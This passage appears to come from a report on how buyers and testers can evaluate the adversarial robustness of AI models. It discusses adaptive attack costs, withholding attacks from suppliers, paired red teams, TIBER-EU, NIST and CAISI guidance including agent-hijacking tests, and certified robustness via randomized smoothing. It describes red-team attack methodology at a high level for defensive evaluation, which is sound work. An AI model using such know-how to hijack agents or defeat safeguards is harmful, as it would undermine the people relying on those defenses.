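Close agreement between teams, as with *Ensemble everything everywhere*, is mildly reassuring, although teams with the same training may miss the same attacks. A program also can't count on agreement, since the attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* (section 6) often found different attacks.

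#### It costs too much

Few figures on working time have been published. One is the five-to-one ratio above, and another is CAISI's statement that its staff spent several days improving AgentDojo for its tests of agent hijacking. Computing time is easier to estimate. In Zhang and colleagues' report, the first team's attack used up to 400 steps with up to 100 random draws per step, or up to 40,000 gradients per image. Each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, so the attack needed up to 80,000 passes per image, about 12 times the 6,700 that AutoAttack needed on an adversarially trained network in section 2.

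The team limited the computation by testing only 100 images. At 11.3% accuracy, the sampling error is about ±6 points, which is small compared with the 50 points that AutoAttack had missed. A program with limited computing power should usually run a strong attack on a few hundred images before it runs a weak one on ten thousand, because testing a tenth of the images makes the interval only about three times as wide.

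#### Suppliers will train against a public suite

Carlini and colleagues consider it dangerous to test a model with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was the strongest known. Once the defense has adapted to the attack, a different attack would probably be stronger against it. A well-known suite makes this problem more likely because developers can train their defenses against its attacks.

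Withholding test data is only a partial answer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions that NIST started a testbed in July 2026 that evaluates models on "sequestered data". But a known attack misses the same weaknesses on hidden images as on public ones (section 8), so the program would also have to withhold some of the attacks. The supplier can't look for bugs in a secret attack, though, and Fort's discovery shows how useful that can be. A sensible compromise is to keep an attack secret until the models have been scored, then release it for inspection and write a replacement for the next round.

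New versions of the suite also help. A program that has kept the old models can keep the scores comparable with little computation by running only the newly added attack on each model and combining the results with the stored ones, image by image. Adding an attack to the AttackBench ranking likewise doesn't require rerunning the earlier ones.

#### Nobody can compare the bidders

*Application*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, distinguishes two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must refer to the same quantity, and the tests must measure that quantity accurately. Using the same threat model, images and success rule for every bidder meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because the search error may differ between bidders.

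Equal budgets and paired teams reduce that difference. With two bidders, one team could attack system A and then system B, while the other team starts with B. Each system then faces both teams, one of them fresh and the other possibly tired or better practised. Each finished attack should also be tried on the other bidder's system if it can run there. In the competition that CAISI analyzed (section 7), attacks carried over mainly from more robust models to less robust ones. If attacks developed against A also break B, but those developed against B don't break A, that is some evidence that A is more robust, beyond the two scores.

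Even so, the program would be comparing two upper bounds on robustness, so a lead of 3 points after equal effort shouldn't affect the decision, though a lead of 30 should. NIST recommends plotting robustness against accuracy on unaltered inputs. If one bidder leads on robustness and the other on accuracy, the buyer has to decide which matters more.

### Precedents in cryptography and banking

Cryptographers have long separated repeatable tests from open-ended attacks. NIST's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program gives a product a set of inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Any accredited laboratory should get the same result. The test shows that the product computes the algorithm correctly, but cryptographers don't treat it as evidence that the algorithm is secure.

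That evidence comes from cryptanalysts who try to break the algorithm in public. NIST chose the encryption standard AES in 2000 after a competition in which researchers around the world attacked fifteen candidates. A product can pass validation even when cryptanalysts have broken its algorithm. In 2017, researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, which SHA-1 was supposed to make infeasible. Products that had passed validation still computed SHA-1 correctly.

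An attack suite is repeatable, like validation, but it has no list of correct answers, so its score is weaker evidence. The larger difference is that AES has stayed the same for a quarter of a century, and every failed attack adds to confidence in it. A new defense has no such history, and a retrained model inherits only part of its predecessor's. Buyers who want the kind of confidence that cryptographers have should prefer a few well-studied designs to a new one in every product.

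The way banks are tested is a closer model for the tailored attack. In 2018, the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing financial institutions. Specialists first study who might attack the bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems, without most of the staff knowing. The test ends with a plan for repairs instead of a pass or a fail. The authorities confirm that the test followed the framework, so that their counterparts in other countries can accept it.

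Since 2025, EU law has required selected financial firms to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years, with at least twelve weeks of active attack. The rules fix the roles, sequence, minimum effort and documents, but leave the attack itself to the red team. The US military's two-stage cyber test divides the work similarly. TIBER-EU is "repeatable" in the second sense but isn't designed to be in the third, because it isn't meant to rank banks. A buyer choosing between bidders also needs the paired teams.

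### What NIST and other bodies ask for

Public bodies now say that testers should adapt attacks to the defense, but their detailed procedures cover other kinds of test. In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST calls for evaluation against "strong adaptive attacks" and refers readers to researchers' own guidelines for the method. It says that the inventors of a defense should try to break it, but acknowledges that this is difficult and slow. It also laments the lack of reliable benchmarks, which makes published results "routinely incomparable". NIST therefore supports both tailoring and standardization but gives no procedure that combines them.

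CAISI, which is part of NIST, also said in its report on agent hijacking that "[e]valuations need to be adaptive." But its first detailed guidance is about how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents this guidance, the draft AI 800-2 of January 2026. CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and recommends them mainly where time, expertise or resources are short. It expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. In the same month, CAISI (2026) asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, which suggests that it did not consider the methods settled.

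International guidance has the same gap. A July 2026 best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves out red-team testing, even the parts that testers can automate.

Two broader NIST projects address test design in general. In 2025, NIST published an outline for an AI testing standard that would provide a framework around existing and future ISO/IEC standards. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft AI 200-2 offers a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests". That leaves room for tailored attacks, but organizations that each build their own test will have trouble comparing results. For now, a buyer who wants a tailored attack in a contract will have to write most of the terms.

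### Certification as an alternative

A certificate avoids search error, because a proof covers every attack that the threat model allows, including those that nobody has invented. It is also repeatable in all three senses. With both bounds, a program can reach a decision that attacks alone never support. These are the possible outcomes for a requirement of 50% robust accuracy, leaving sampling error aside:

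| Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62% | Met |
| 30% | 45% | Not met |
| 30% | 58% | Undecided |

The third outcome is common with current methods. Formal verification, described in section 1, is one of the two main routes to a certificate in NIST's taxonomy. It scales poorly to large networks and supports only some of the operations they use. Formal methods are also expensive, so engineers in aviation and cryptography, where these methods have a long history, use them mainly where regulations require it.

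The other route, randomized smoothing, works even for networks that classify ImageNet photographs. The defense adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and answers with the most frequent class. If that class wins clearly enough, no small change to the image can overturn the result. In the version by Cohen and colleagues, which NIST credits as an improvement on the original, the answer is safe within a radius of

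R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.64. R is a straight-line distance across all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves the image by 8/255 · √3072, or 1.74, well beyond the radius. The certificate guarantees the answer only up to a uniform change of about 3/255. More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to classify, so accuracy on unaltered images falls. Testers must also estimate p from a sample, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

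Carlini and colleagues point out a limit that both routes share. The proof covers only the images in the test, so certified accuracy still has sampling error. After retraining, the program has to compute the certificates again because the weights have changed. A certificate also holds only for the threat model in the proof. For example, a certificate for small changes to every pixel doesn't cover a printed patch in the scene, which changes a few pixels a lot.

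Robustness is harder to guarantee for language models. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behavior, some prompt can trigger it. Training that makes the behavior rarer doesn't remove those prompts, so a buyer can ask how much effort it takes to find one but can't expect proof that none exists.
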